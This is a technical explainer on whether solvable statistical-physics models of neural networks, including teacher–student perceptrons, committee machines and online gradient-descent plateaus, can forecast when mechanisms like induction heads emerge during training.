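# Can solvable models from statistical physics predict when a mechanism emerges in training?

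## What does it mean to predict when a mechanism emerges?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights and uses gradient descent to change them in small steps that reduce the network's average error on a set of examples, called its loss. Researchers can sometimes identify a computation that particular weights in a trained network carry out. Such a computation is called a mechanism, and a mechanism made of several parts is called a circuit. Some mechanisms form within a short stretch of training, or appear only once the network has had more than a certain amount of data. Since the late 1980s, physicists have studied simplified networks whose learned state they can calculate from a few equations, using methods first developed for magnets and other systems of many interacting particles. These calculations give thresholds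 and times for sudden changes in what a network has learned. It is much less clear whether they can do so for today's language models.

Researchers have closely followed the induction head, a mechanism found in transformers, through training. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Information moves from one token to another through parts called attention heads. For each token, a head computes a score against every token up to that point. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average information from those positions and adds the result to the token's vector. When almost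 all the weight falls on one position, the head in effect copies from it.

The induction head completes repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the network predicts B when A appears again. A copying head in an earlier layer first attends to the immediately preceding token and writes that token's identity into the current vector, so the vector at B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions that record A as the preceding token, such as B's, and raises the probability that B comes next. Unlike a memorized table of common word pairs, this circuit works for any A and B, including random pairs.

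Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They gave every head a prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly it attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one. To gauge how much a model gains from a longer context, they also measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gain stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) early on, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then held steady. It leveled off at about the same value across many model sizes, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change, which fits a circuit that needs two heads in sequence. When the team changed the architecture so that a single head could use the previous token directly, one-layer models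 acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the gain. For the large models, the evidence was correlational and came from about 15 snapshots saved during training.

### By how much data, at which step, at what size

A token count for when a mechanism emerges combines two quantities that theorists treat separately, the number of training steps and the amount of data. They rise together in ordinary language-model training because nearly every step uses new text. A small experiment can separate them. One can train on a fixed set of P examples until the model stops changing, then repeat with larger P to find how much data the mechanism requires. Or one can keep the data fixed and record the training step at which the mechanism appears.

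Much of the public argument about emergence has concerned model size rather than training time. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. But a threshold in size can reflect when models acquire the ability during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined public models of five sizes, each trained from ten seeds (a seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and, often, its data order). They defined the point of emergence as the first training step at which the model's top-ranked next token is the correct one. On a simple repetition task, the larger models reached this point earlier on average, and some of the smallest had not reached it when training stopped.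 In a comparison of only the finished models, the ability would therefore have appeared to emerge with size.

### Equilibrium and dynamical predictions

Predicting how much data a mechanism requires and predicting when it emerges in training require different calculations. An equilibrium calculation identifies the best solution for a given amount of data, regardless of the path training takes. A dynamical calculation gives the training step at which gradient descent reaches a solution.

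*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyzes both kinds of transition in a small network that compresses inputs with six features into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. Many of the network's solutions are regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the six features and drops the last, while a hexagon represents all six. For n training examples, the calculation gives each solution a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the loss, λ measures the solution's complexity, and lower scores are favored. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a complexity of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a complexity of 8.5. Because n grows faster than log n, the simpler pentagon is favored until n is large enough for the hexagon's lower loss to outweigh its greater complexity. This switch is an equilibrium prediction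 about the amount of data and doesn't involve training steps.

Gradient descent on the same network also proceeds by sudden drops, from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. Chen and colleagues conjecture that each such drop has an underlying equilibrium switch. But not every equilibrium switch produces a drop, and even in this small network one of the predicted switches never appeared in training. So an equilibrium threshold marks when a mechanism becomes favorable, but a network may still take a long time to find it or never find it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the attention pattern that the data favor most "separately from whether an optimizer reaches it". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a dynamical result, that the training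 time until an induction head appears grows as the square of the context length.

### What makes a model solvable

Most of these calculations use the teacher–student setup, which *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) describes in general form. Here the teacher is a network with known weights that labels randomly drawn inputs, and a student network has to recover the rule from the inputs and labels. The setup is artificial, but unlike with real data, the correct rule is known, so one can measure exactly how close the student has come to it. The inputs also follow a known probability distribution, so one can average over all possible training sets.

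The next ingredient is a limit of very large size. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention layer that learns from n sentences, where each token is a vector of d random numbers. Both n and d go to infinity while their ratio α = n/d, called the sample complexity, stays fixed. The number of weights in the layer is proportional to d, so α is proportional to the number of examples per weight. If d grew while n stayed fixed, there would soon be too little data to learn anything. At fixed α, the difficulty of the task stabilizes, and any threshold occurs at a definite value of α. For example, a threshold at α = 2 would mean 2,000 sentences for d = 1,000 and 20,000 for d = 10,000.

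In this limit, a few summary numbers contain all the information that matters. One is the overlap between student and teacher, which is the average, over the d coordinates, of each student weight times the corresponding teacher weight. An overlap of zero means that the student has learned nothing about the teacher's direction. Because the overlap is an average over d terms, its random variation from one training set to the next shrinks roughly as one over the square root of d, to about 3% at d = 1,000 and 1% at d = 10,000. Two students with different training sets therefore end up with different weights but practically the same overlap. A number that measures how far a mechanism has formed is called an order parameter. Cui and colleagues need only a few order parameters, including the student's overlap with the teacher and with the vectors that mark each token's position in the sentence.

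The order parameters obey closed equations, meaning that each one is a function only of the others and α. This reduces a problem with millions of weights to a handful of equations that a computer can solve by iteration. Solving them for many values of α and comparing the losses shows where the solution with the lowest loss changes. Cui and colleagues wanted such a theory because nobody knew whether mechanisms in language models emerge through a fast but smooth change or at a sharp boundary between regimes. The limit makes that distinction exact, and they note that such theories usually match simulations closely even at moderate sizes. However, the theory assumes a teacher network and tokens that are random Gaussian vectors, and language has neither. It is also unclear which quantities to send to infinity for a real model.

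Physicists often derive the closed equations by the replica method, which *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) sets out for networks with few hidden units. The method gives every possible setting of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), so as β grows, the probability concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. The partition function, Z, is the sum of this expression over all settings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. But Z depends on the training set, and averaging something divided by Z over all training sets is intractable. Averaging a whole-number power of Z is much easier, since Z to the power s describes s copies of the student, called replicas, trained on the same data. After the average over data, the copies affect one another only through their overlaps with each other and with the teacher, and these overlaps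 are the order parameters. The last step extends the resulting formula from whole-number s to s = 0, where it gives the average that was intractable to compute directly. The method assumes that this extension is legitimate and, in its simplest form, that all copies are interchangeable. Neither assumption has a general proof, though mathematicians later proved the predicted transitions for some models, including those in early work on single-layer networks.

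### Continuous transitions, jumps and crossovers

Once a calculation has reduced the network to a single order parameter m, the probability of finding the trained network at m is usually proportional to exp(−Λ s(m)), where s(m) is a smooth curve and Λ is a very large number that grows with the size of the system. Almost all the probability is then at the lowest point of s(m). As the amount of data changes, the curve changes shape and its lowest point moves. The type of transition depends on how that point moves. Lavie and colleagues explain the types with short polynomials, an approach that physicists call Landau theory, and this section uses simplified versions of their two examples.

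Let the curve be a m² + m⁴, where a is a control quantity that falls as data are added. When a is positive, the lowest point is m = 0, and the mechanism is absent. When a is negative, the lowest points are m = ±√(−a/2). Now let the curve be a m² − m⁴ + m⁶ instead. The table gives the lowest point of each curve, taking the positive value where there are two.

| a | Lowest point of a m² + m⁴ | Lowest point of a m² − m⁴ + m⁶ |
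|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The curve a m² + m⁴ has a second-order transition at a = 0. The order parameter is exactly zero for a ≥ 0 and rises continuously but steeply as a falls below 0. The curve a m² − m⁴ + m⁶ has a first-order transition at a = 0.25, where the order parameter jumps from 0 to 0.71. The curve itself changes smoothly. It has one valley at zero and another further out, which sinks as a falls until the two are equally deep at a = 0.25. The factor Λ makes the switch sharp. At a = 0.24 the outer valley is deeper by only 0.005, but with Λ = 10,000 this makes it e⁵⁰ times more probable than the valley at zero.

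The jump also shows how equilibrium and dynamical predictions can differ. The equilibrium threshold is a = 0.25, where a hill of height 0.019 separates the two valleys. Without noise, a network that starts near m = 0 only moves downhill, so it stays there until the valley at zero disappears at a = 0. With some noise, it switches at a value of a between 0 and 0.25, after a delay that the equilibrium calculation does not predict.

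A crossover is a fast change with no exact threshold. Adding a slight tilt to the curve with the continuous transition gives a m² + m⁴ − 0.01m. The lowest point is now at about m = 0.01 when a = 0.5, m = 0.14 when a = 0, and m = 0.505 when a = −0.5. Its position is never exactly zero and changes with a without a kink. On a coarse plot, this would be hard to tell from a true transition. The same difficulty arises with every real network, because transitions in the strict sense exist only in the limit of infinite size. Lavie and colleagues note that in a finite system they are always somewhat rounded. An experimenter can repeat the measurement at several sizes and see whether the rise gets steeper.

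### Does the abruptness lie in the model or in the measure?

A curve can also look abrupt because of how it was scored. In the simplest case, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score grows steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a cutoff, so the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many reported emergent abilities arise from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the test counts an answer as correct only when all L tokens are right, then accuracy is approximately p to the power L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%.

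"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains depend on the scoring rule, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family of models. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to rise suddenly with model size, but rescoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement. A larger test set showed that the small models were already above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the correct option ranks highest.

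Several replies accept the arithmetic but dispute how much it explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of the smooth substitute metrics measure the wrong thing, because a model can assign more probability to the correct option without getting better at distinguishing it from the wrong ones. The paper still finds a tipping point with continuous metrics that avoid this problem, once pre-training loss falls below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to tasks such as modular arithmetic where the abrupt change remains after the metric is changed.

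Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained small transformers on addition, using hundreds of random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not, and the groups remained separate under a continuous error measure. The same split appeared across 80 runs in which they reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter language model and trained it further on text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They argue that the probability of success rises gradually with size, and that a plot with one run per size shows a sudden jump wherever a run happens to land in the successful group. If they are right, forecasts near a threshold should give a probability rather than a single date, which would be misleading.

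Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behavior but not others, and that it remains open which jumps reflect real changes in internal mechanisms. Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "when". Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about comparisons between models of different sizes, while some of the best counterevidence is about single training runs. For example, Baherwani and colleagues see the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, jump during training. But their saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so "abrupt" there means within 1,000 steps.

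An order parameter inside the network avoids part of this trouble. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measures induction strength, the attention weight on the correct earlier label minus the weight on the incorrect one. This measure has no cutoff and doesn't require every token in a string to be right. In a solvable model, the choice of measure matters even less. If the order parameter really jumps, any continuous and strictly increasing rescaling of it jumps at the same place.

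For finite networks this protection is only partial, because softmax is a steep function. If a head spreads its attention over 100 positions and its raw score for the right position exceeds all the others by 2, that position gets 7% of the weight. At an advantage of 4.6 it gets 50%, and at 7 it gets 92%, so a steady rise in the score looks like a sudden rise in attention. Barez and colleagues also describe controlled experiments in which many heads each became induction-like gradually while their combined effect on the loss was sharp. The date assigned to a mechanism also depends on the rule used to define it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which different models acquire a set of tasks. The average correlation between the orders is 0.86 when a task counts as learned at a fixed score of 0.5, but 0.53 when the threshold is half of each model's own best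 performance.

A forecast therefore has to name the mechanism and the measure, and give a threshold or a date, with a margin of error, before anyone has looked. For example, a forecast for the induction head might be that in a two-layer transformer of a specified size, some head's prefix-matching score will pass 0.5 between 2 and 3 billion tokens in nine runs out of ten. Much of the theory supplies only part of this. The square law of Muşat and colleagues implies that doubling the context length quadruples the waiting time, but someone has to measure the waiting time at one length before the law can give a date. An equilibrium threshold gives an amount of data but not a training step. Experiments that look for early signs inside networks mostly fall short for a different reason. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all of them chose their signal after training had finished, then traced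 it back through saved checkpoints.

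## How much data does a two-layer network need before its units specialize?

For one version of the perceptron, a very simple network, a few lines of arithmetic give an amount of data beyond which the student must have found the teacher's exact weights. A perceptron has no hidden units. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1. Györgyi (1990) and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) studied the version whose weights can only be +1 or −1. A teacher with random ±1 weights labels n random inputs, and a student looks for ±1 weights that reproduce every label. The question is how large α = n/d must be before only the teacher's weights reproduce them all.

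### Counting the wrong students

With d weights of ±1, there are 2^d possible students. A student's overlap R with the teacher is the share of its weights that match the teacher's minus the share that don't. The share of correct weights is therefore p = (1 + R)/2, so a student with R = 0.7 has 85% of its weights right. The number of students at overlap R is about exp(d S(R)), where S(R) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

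Most of these students fail on some example. The 1997 review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* gives the error rate at overlap R as arccos(R)/π, which is the angle between the two weight vectors as a fraction of a half turn. A student therefore fits one random example with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, and fits all αd of them with that probability raised to the power αd. Multiplying the number of students by this chance gives the expected number of survivors at overlap R:

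exp( d × [ S(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π) ] )

Once the bracket is negative, the expected number shrinks exponentially as d grows. Setting the bracket to zero gives the value of α at which this decrease begins for each overlap.

| Overlap R | Weights that match the teacher | Errors on new inputs | α beyond which no survivors are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 1.39 |
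| 0.7 | 85% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 4.5% | 0.68 |

The largest value, about 1.448, occurs near R = 0.7. Above that value, a large network has practically no chance of fitting the data with wrong weights. The last row also shows why learning ends in a jump. Flipping only one weight in 200 changes the label of about one input in 22, so the data rule out students very close to the teacher early, but rule out students with 85% of the weights right much later. Once the last of those are ruled out, the overlap of a student that still fits the data jumps from well below 1 to 1.

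The true threshold is lower than 1.448, because rare training sets can inflate the expected number of wrong students that fit the data. If one training set in a thousand left a million wrong students and all the others left none, the average would be a thousand even though a typical training set leaves none. The replica method avoids this by averaging the logarithm of the number of survivors. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that this method gives a threshold of α ≈ 1.245, above which only the teacher fits the data. Exponentially many students fit below that value. The threshold can't be below 1, since the teacher's weights contain d bits of information and each label supplies at most one.

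The replica value was a conjecture for decades. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the underlying formula for this perceptron and for a broad class of other single-layer models. They calculated numerically that the jump occurs at 1.249, which differs negligibly from the replica value. They also studied a perceptron whose weights are a mixture of zeros and Gaussian random numbers. Its best achievable error falls smoothly with α, without a transition, so even in a single-layer network the jump depends on which weights are allowed.

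### Why hidden units start out alike

The committee machine adds a hidden layer of K perceptrons, each with its own weights, and outputs their majority vote. Schwarze and Hertz (1992) used the replica method to study how such networks learn from a teacher of the same kind. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) later made much of this work more mathematically rigorous and added an algorithm that can run on actual data.

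With two hidden units, the label is +1 when both units output +1, −1 when both output −1, and 0 when they disagree. Exchanging the teacher's weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, changes no label, and this symmetry determines what a student can learn first. Let u be the component of an input along w₁ + w₂ and v its component along w₁ − w₂. Two random weight vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and equally long, so the label is 0 when |v| > |u| and the sign of u otherwise.

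The average of all inputs labeled +1 therefore points along w₁ + w₂, and a student can begin to learn this direction from very little data. Averaging doesn't reveal w₁ − w₂, because v is positive as often as negative whatever the label. The difference between the two units affects only the variance of v, which is about 1.64 among the examples labeled 0 and 0.36 among the rest. But when n is only a small multiple of d, some directions will have an unusual variance by chance, and w₁ − w₂ does not stand out among them. Until there is enough data for it to stand out, the best estimate for both units is the direction of w₁ + w₂.

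Past a critical α, the difference becomes detectable and the units specialize, meaning each student unit aligns with a different teacher unit. For Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues put the threshold at α ≈ 2.04. The transition is second-order, and its order parameter is how much more a student unit overlaps with its own teacher unit than with the other one. Simulations with d = 10,000 closely matched the calculated curves. Aubin and colleagues also showed that linear units never specialize, regardless of the amount of data.

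When K is large, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to K, and the transition becomes first-order. A specialized solution first exists at α ≈ 7.17K but becomes the favored one only at α ≈ 7.65K. The network has Kd weights, so the second figure is about 7.65 examples per weight. Below this threshold, the best achievable error levels off at about 0.28 as data are added. At the threshold it drops abruptly, then declines roughly as 1.25K/α.

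Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula for committees with a fixed number of units, but their proof relies on one technical assumption they did not establish. For large K, they also assume that the overlaps have a simple form in which all units play equivalent roles, and they let d go to infinity before K does, so those figures are less secure.

### Enough data in principle, enough for an algorithm

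The thresholds above assume unlimited computing. For a ±1 perceptron with d = 1,000, an exhaustive search over students would require checking about 10³⁰¹ sets of weights. An efficient algorithm's running time grows only as a power of d. The standard benchmark for these problems is approximate message passing, which keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and repeatedly updates both using all the examples. It uses the teacher's architecture and the distribution of the teacher's weights as known inputs. In the limit of large d, researchers can calculate the exact overlap between its estimates and the teacher's weights at each step. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no efficient algorithm does better on these problems.

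| Network | α that suffices in principle | α that message passing needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, ±1 weights | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Two hidden units, Gaussian weights | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Two hidden units, ±1 weights | 1.54 | 1.99 |
| K hidden units (K large), Gaussian weights | 7.65K | at least of order K² |

In the rows with ±1 weights, the figures are for perfect learning. With two such units, message passing begins to specialize at 1.58 but makes errors until 1.99, whereas an ideal learner would go straight to zero error at 1.54. The gap is by far the widest in the last row. For K = 100, message passing would need on the order of 10,000 examples per input dimension, while 765 suffice in principle.

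The gap arises for the same reason as the delay in the previous section's first-order example, where a network stayed in one valley even after a second had become deeper. Message passing starts with almost no information about the teacher and settles in the first valley it reaches. For the ±1 perceptron, the valley at the teacher's weights becomes the deeper one at 1.249, but the algorithm stays in the other valley until that valley disappears at 1.493. Physicists call the interval between these two values the hard phase. Whether any efficient algorithm could succeed there is an open question, and Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues lean towards thinking none could. For two units with Gaussian weights, the transition is continuous, so there is no second valley and no gap.

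Ordinary training can need more data still. Suppose the label is the square of an input's component along one hidden direction. Message passing does better than chance at finding this direction once α exceeds 0.5, a figure for labels equal to the absolute value, which carry the same information. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent needs α ≈ 6.0, which agreed well with experiments. Gradient descent finds the direction only when that direction stands out in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This matrix in effect weights the examples, but less well than the best method would.

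The amount of data that suffices in principle is therefore a lower bound on the amount needed in practice. With two Gaussian units, it is also a good estimate if the algorithm is message passing. With a large committee, a prediction of specialization at 7.65K would be too early by a factor that grows with the number of units. The message-passing value is more realistic, but the twelvefold difference in the last example shows that it is still not a forecast for gradient descent. A forecaster needs to know the task, whether the transition is a jump, and which algorithm does the training.

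### Units that differ because they fit noise

Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, studied a setup closer to ordinary practice. Their student minimizes its training loss plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and its hidden units can use almost any activation function, the nonlinear function that a unit applies to its weighted input. The network is narrow, meaning it has many hidden units but far more inputs. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues fix the output weights at the teacher's values and measure data in examples per trainable weight, n/(Kd).

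Their equations have a symmetric solution, in which all hidden units are interchangeable, and a specialized one, in which they align with different teacher units. In a third kind of solution, which the team calls memorization, the hidden units differ from one another but none aligns with any particular teacher unit. Two students trained separately on the same examples still end up with correlated units. These units have fitted chance features of the training sample, and the student predicts new labels poorly.

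The state the network settles into depends on both the weight decay and the amount of data. When data are scarce, strong weight decay keeps the network in the symmetric state, which predicts better than memorization does. Once there are enough examples for specialization, weight decay has to drop sharply for the units to align with the teacher. If it drops too far, memorization can trap the training again. The best weight decay therefore changes abruptly with the amount of data, and a threshold measured at one weight decay may not hold at another. The type of transition also depends on the activation function. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the transition is continuous when training is noisy and becomes a jump when the noise is low. With a smooth S-shaped function, it is a jump in both cases.

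The team tested the theory on networks with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs, or 5,000 trainable weights. With noise-free labels, an ideal learner would reach zero error from one example per weight, or 5,000 examples. Gradient descent from random weights specialized only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU units and 2.5 for the S-shaped ones, or roughly 12,000 examples, well above the predicted specialization threshold. These figures come from a single training set and a single run of gradient descent at each amount of data, so they give little information about variation between seeds. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends to reach unusual solutions that the calculation leaves out. Their theory uses the simplest form of the replica method, without a proof, and they note that this form may fail in the hard phase.

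In the memorization phase, units can differ from one another, even reproducibly, without having learned anything useful, so differences between units are not enough to identify a mechanism in a real network. Researchers can compare the units with the teacher in a teacher–student experiment, but real data has no teacher, so the evidence has to come from performance on new examples or from what the units do. The same problem arises with attention heads. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) reports both a specialization threshold and a phase in which heads differ by fitting noise.

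### Wide and deep networks

Real networks usually have layers about as wide as their input. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to this case, which researchers had been unable to analyze for decades. If the number of hidden units grows in proportion to d, the number of weights grows as d², so here α means n/d². At d = 200, α = 1 corresponds to 40,000 examples. The team argues that large language models are in a comparable regime, because compute-optimal training increases the number of weights and training tokens in equal proportion.

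With little data, the ideal student learns the linear part of the teacher's function and the best quadratic approximation to the rest, but no student unit matches a teacher unit. The team calls this the universal phase, because the error does not depend on the details of how the teacher's hidden weights are distributed. The shape of the error curve in this phase depends on the activation function. ReLU networks keep improving throughout. For tanh, an S-shaped function with no quadratic part, the error stays flat until specialization and then drops suddenly. Two networks could therefore go through the same internal transition while only one has a long plateau in its error curve.

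Specialization then spreads through the network in a predictable order. Units with the largest output weights align first, because they influence the labels most. There are two transitions if the teacher's output weights come in two sizes, and an endless series of small ones if the weights vary continuously, which makes the overall curve look smoother. In a network with two hidden layers and Gaussian output weights, the first layer specializes before the second. In the equations, the second layer can align with the teacher only if the first already has. Deeper teachers also take more data to learn.

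The team checked these predictions in simulations, some of which used shrunken images of handwritten digits as inputs. The calculated error was accurate except when data were scarce. Although the digit images were realistic inputs, the task was not realistic, because a random teacher network still supplied the labels.

Most of this is not proved. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues believe that their formulas are exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof. They also expect the formulas to be exact for any number of layers under a stricter condition on the activation, which ordinary tanh and ReLU do not meet. They are less sure about other cases. With one hidden layer and a squared activation, the units provably never specialize, but the team's equations seem to predict that they do when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. This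 may be a numerical error, since the competing solutions have almost equal scores, but it concerns whether the units specialize, which is the question a forecast would have to answer.

Even a correct threshold would not predict how long training takes. The team trained networks from random weights with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and with a Monte Carlo method that samples weights at random according to how well they fit the data. When the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, both methods quickly reached a plateau that corresponds in the theory to the universal phase. The time they took to leave it grew exponentially with d. Giving the student five times as many hidden units as the teacher lowered Adam's error on the plateau but did not make specialization feasible. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights.

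Exponential waiting times make it risky to extrapolate from small experiments. If the wait doubled with every 20 input dimensions, for example, a network with d = 400 would need about 1,000 times as many steps as one with d = 200 at the same α. The small network might specialize within hours, while the large one might stay on its plateau for the entire training run.

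## How long does gradient descent take to find a hidden feature?

If a network has only a few hidden units and sees each training example once, physicists can calculate its whole path through training. The number of steps it spends on a plateau before finding a hidden feature then usually grows as a power of the input dimension d, rather than exponentially, and the power depends heavily on the target. In this one-pass setting, each step uses one new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples n, and α = n/d measures both training time and data.

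### The plateau in a two-layer network

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a committee whose output is the sum of its K hidden units, each with a smooth S-shaped activation. A teacher of the same kind labels random inputs. They followed two sets of overlaps, R between student and teacher units and Q between pairs of student units. When d is large, the randomness of individual steps averages out, and the overlaps follow smooth curves:

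dR_in/dα = η ⟨δ_i y_n⟩

dQ_ik/dα = η ⟨δ_i x_k + δ_k x_i⟩ + η² ⟨δ_i δ_k⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The weighted inputs of student unit i and teacher unit n are x_i and y_n, and δ_i is the network's error multiplied by the slope of unit i's activation. Angle brackets denote an average over inputs. Like the equilibrium equations, these equations are closed, so a computer can calculate how the overlaps change throughout training from their initial values.

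With three student and three teacher units, the error first drops quickly and then stays near 0.020. On this plateau, every student unit has the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit. The network is near a saddle, a point where the loss has zero slope but decreases in some directions. For the network to escape, each student unit has to increase its overlap with one teacher unit and reduce its overlap with the others. At first this change has almost no effect on the error, so the units begin to specialize before the error falls noticeably.

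Let r be the small amount by which a unit favors one teacher unit. Near the saddle, r grows exponentially, and it takes a time (τ/η) ln(r₁/r₀) to grow from r₀ to r₁. Saad and Solla's formula gives τ ≈ 21.7 for K = 3 units and about 2πK for large K. With K = 3 and η = 0.1, α must increase by about 217 for r to grow by a factor of e.

Random weight vectors have overlaps of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000 and 0.001 for d = 1,000,000. The overlap takes about 2.1 time constants to grow to 0.26 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. A thousandfold increase in d therefore adds only about 750 units of α at η = 0.1, and the number of examples grows as d log d. Saad and Solla started their own calculations from overlaps below 10⁻¹², which random weights would need about 10²⁴ inputs to have, so their plots show much longer plateaus than a network of ordinary size would have.

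Adding hidden units barely shortens the time needed to find the feature. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) analyzes networks whose units square their input. Early in training, each student unit aligns with the teacher independently, so extra units mostly raise the chance that one starts out better aligned. By the paper's formula, with 10,000 inputs and three teacher units, widening the student from 3 units to 30 cuts the time by less than 10%, even if the learning rate rises in proportion to the width. This result may not carry over to transformers, since Baherwani and colleagues' larger language models learned a repetition task earlier on average than their smaller ones.

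The update rule and the inputs matter more. West and Saad (1997), in *On-line learning with adaptive back-propagation in two-layer networks*, changed one factor in gradient descent to magnify small differences between hidden units. With three units and a small learning rate, r grows about 2.9 times faster by their formula, and for large networks the advantage is proportional to K. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, replaced the usual uncorrelated inputs with ones that vary a lot in some directions and progressively less in others, as real data often do. As the number of distinct variance levels rose, the plateau shortened and eventually disappeared. Its length also varied between random draws of the weights, and this variation need not shrink as the network grows.

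### The information exponent

The escape from Saad and Solla's plateau is exponential because the push away from the saddle is proportional to the distance from it. For other targets, the loss is flatter near the starting point, so escape takes much longer. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020), Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath calculated how much longer for a target y = f(z), where z is the input's component along one hidden direction. If m is the student's overlap with that direction, the average loss near m = 0 is a constant minus a multiple of m^k, where k is the information exponent.

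For Gaussian inputs and a student that uses the same f, the exponent k is the degree of the lowest non-constant Hermite polynomial that appears when f is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first three non-constant ones are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and they are uncorrelated with one another. Small changes to f can change k. For example, z³ has k = 1 because it is correlated with z, but z³ − 3z has k = 3 because subtracting 3z removes that correlation.

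The time to find the direction follows from m's starting value, about 1/√d, and its growth per step. The slope of m^k is proportional to m^(k−1), so a typical step increases m by about (η/d) m^(k−1).

- For k = 1, the push is constant, and m becomes large after about d/η steps.
- For k = 2, m grows exponentially, which takes about (d/η) log d steps.
- For k of 3 or more, the push is so weak at the start that most of the time goes into the first doubling of m. Dividing the initial m by the initial push gives T ≈ d^(k/2)/η steps.

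For k ≥ 3, the learning rate also has to shrink as d grows. Each step uses a single example, which adds a random error of about η/d to m. Over T steps these errors add up to about η√T/d, and they obscure the signal unless their total stays below the initial overlap of 1/√d. The largest safe learning rate is therefore about √(d/T). Substituting it into T ≈ d^(k/2)/η gives T ≈ d^(k−1).

| Target f(z) | k | Steps needed | For d = 1,000 | If d doubles |
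|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, z³ or ReLU | 1 | d | 1,000 | × 2 |
| z² or absolute value of z | 2 | d log d | 7,000 | × 2.2 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 million | × 4 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1 billion | × 8 |

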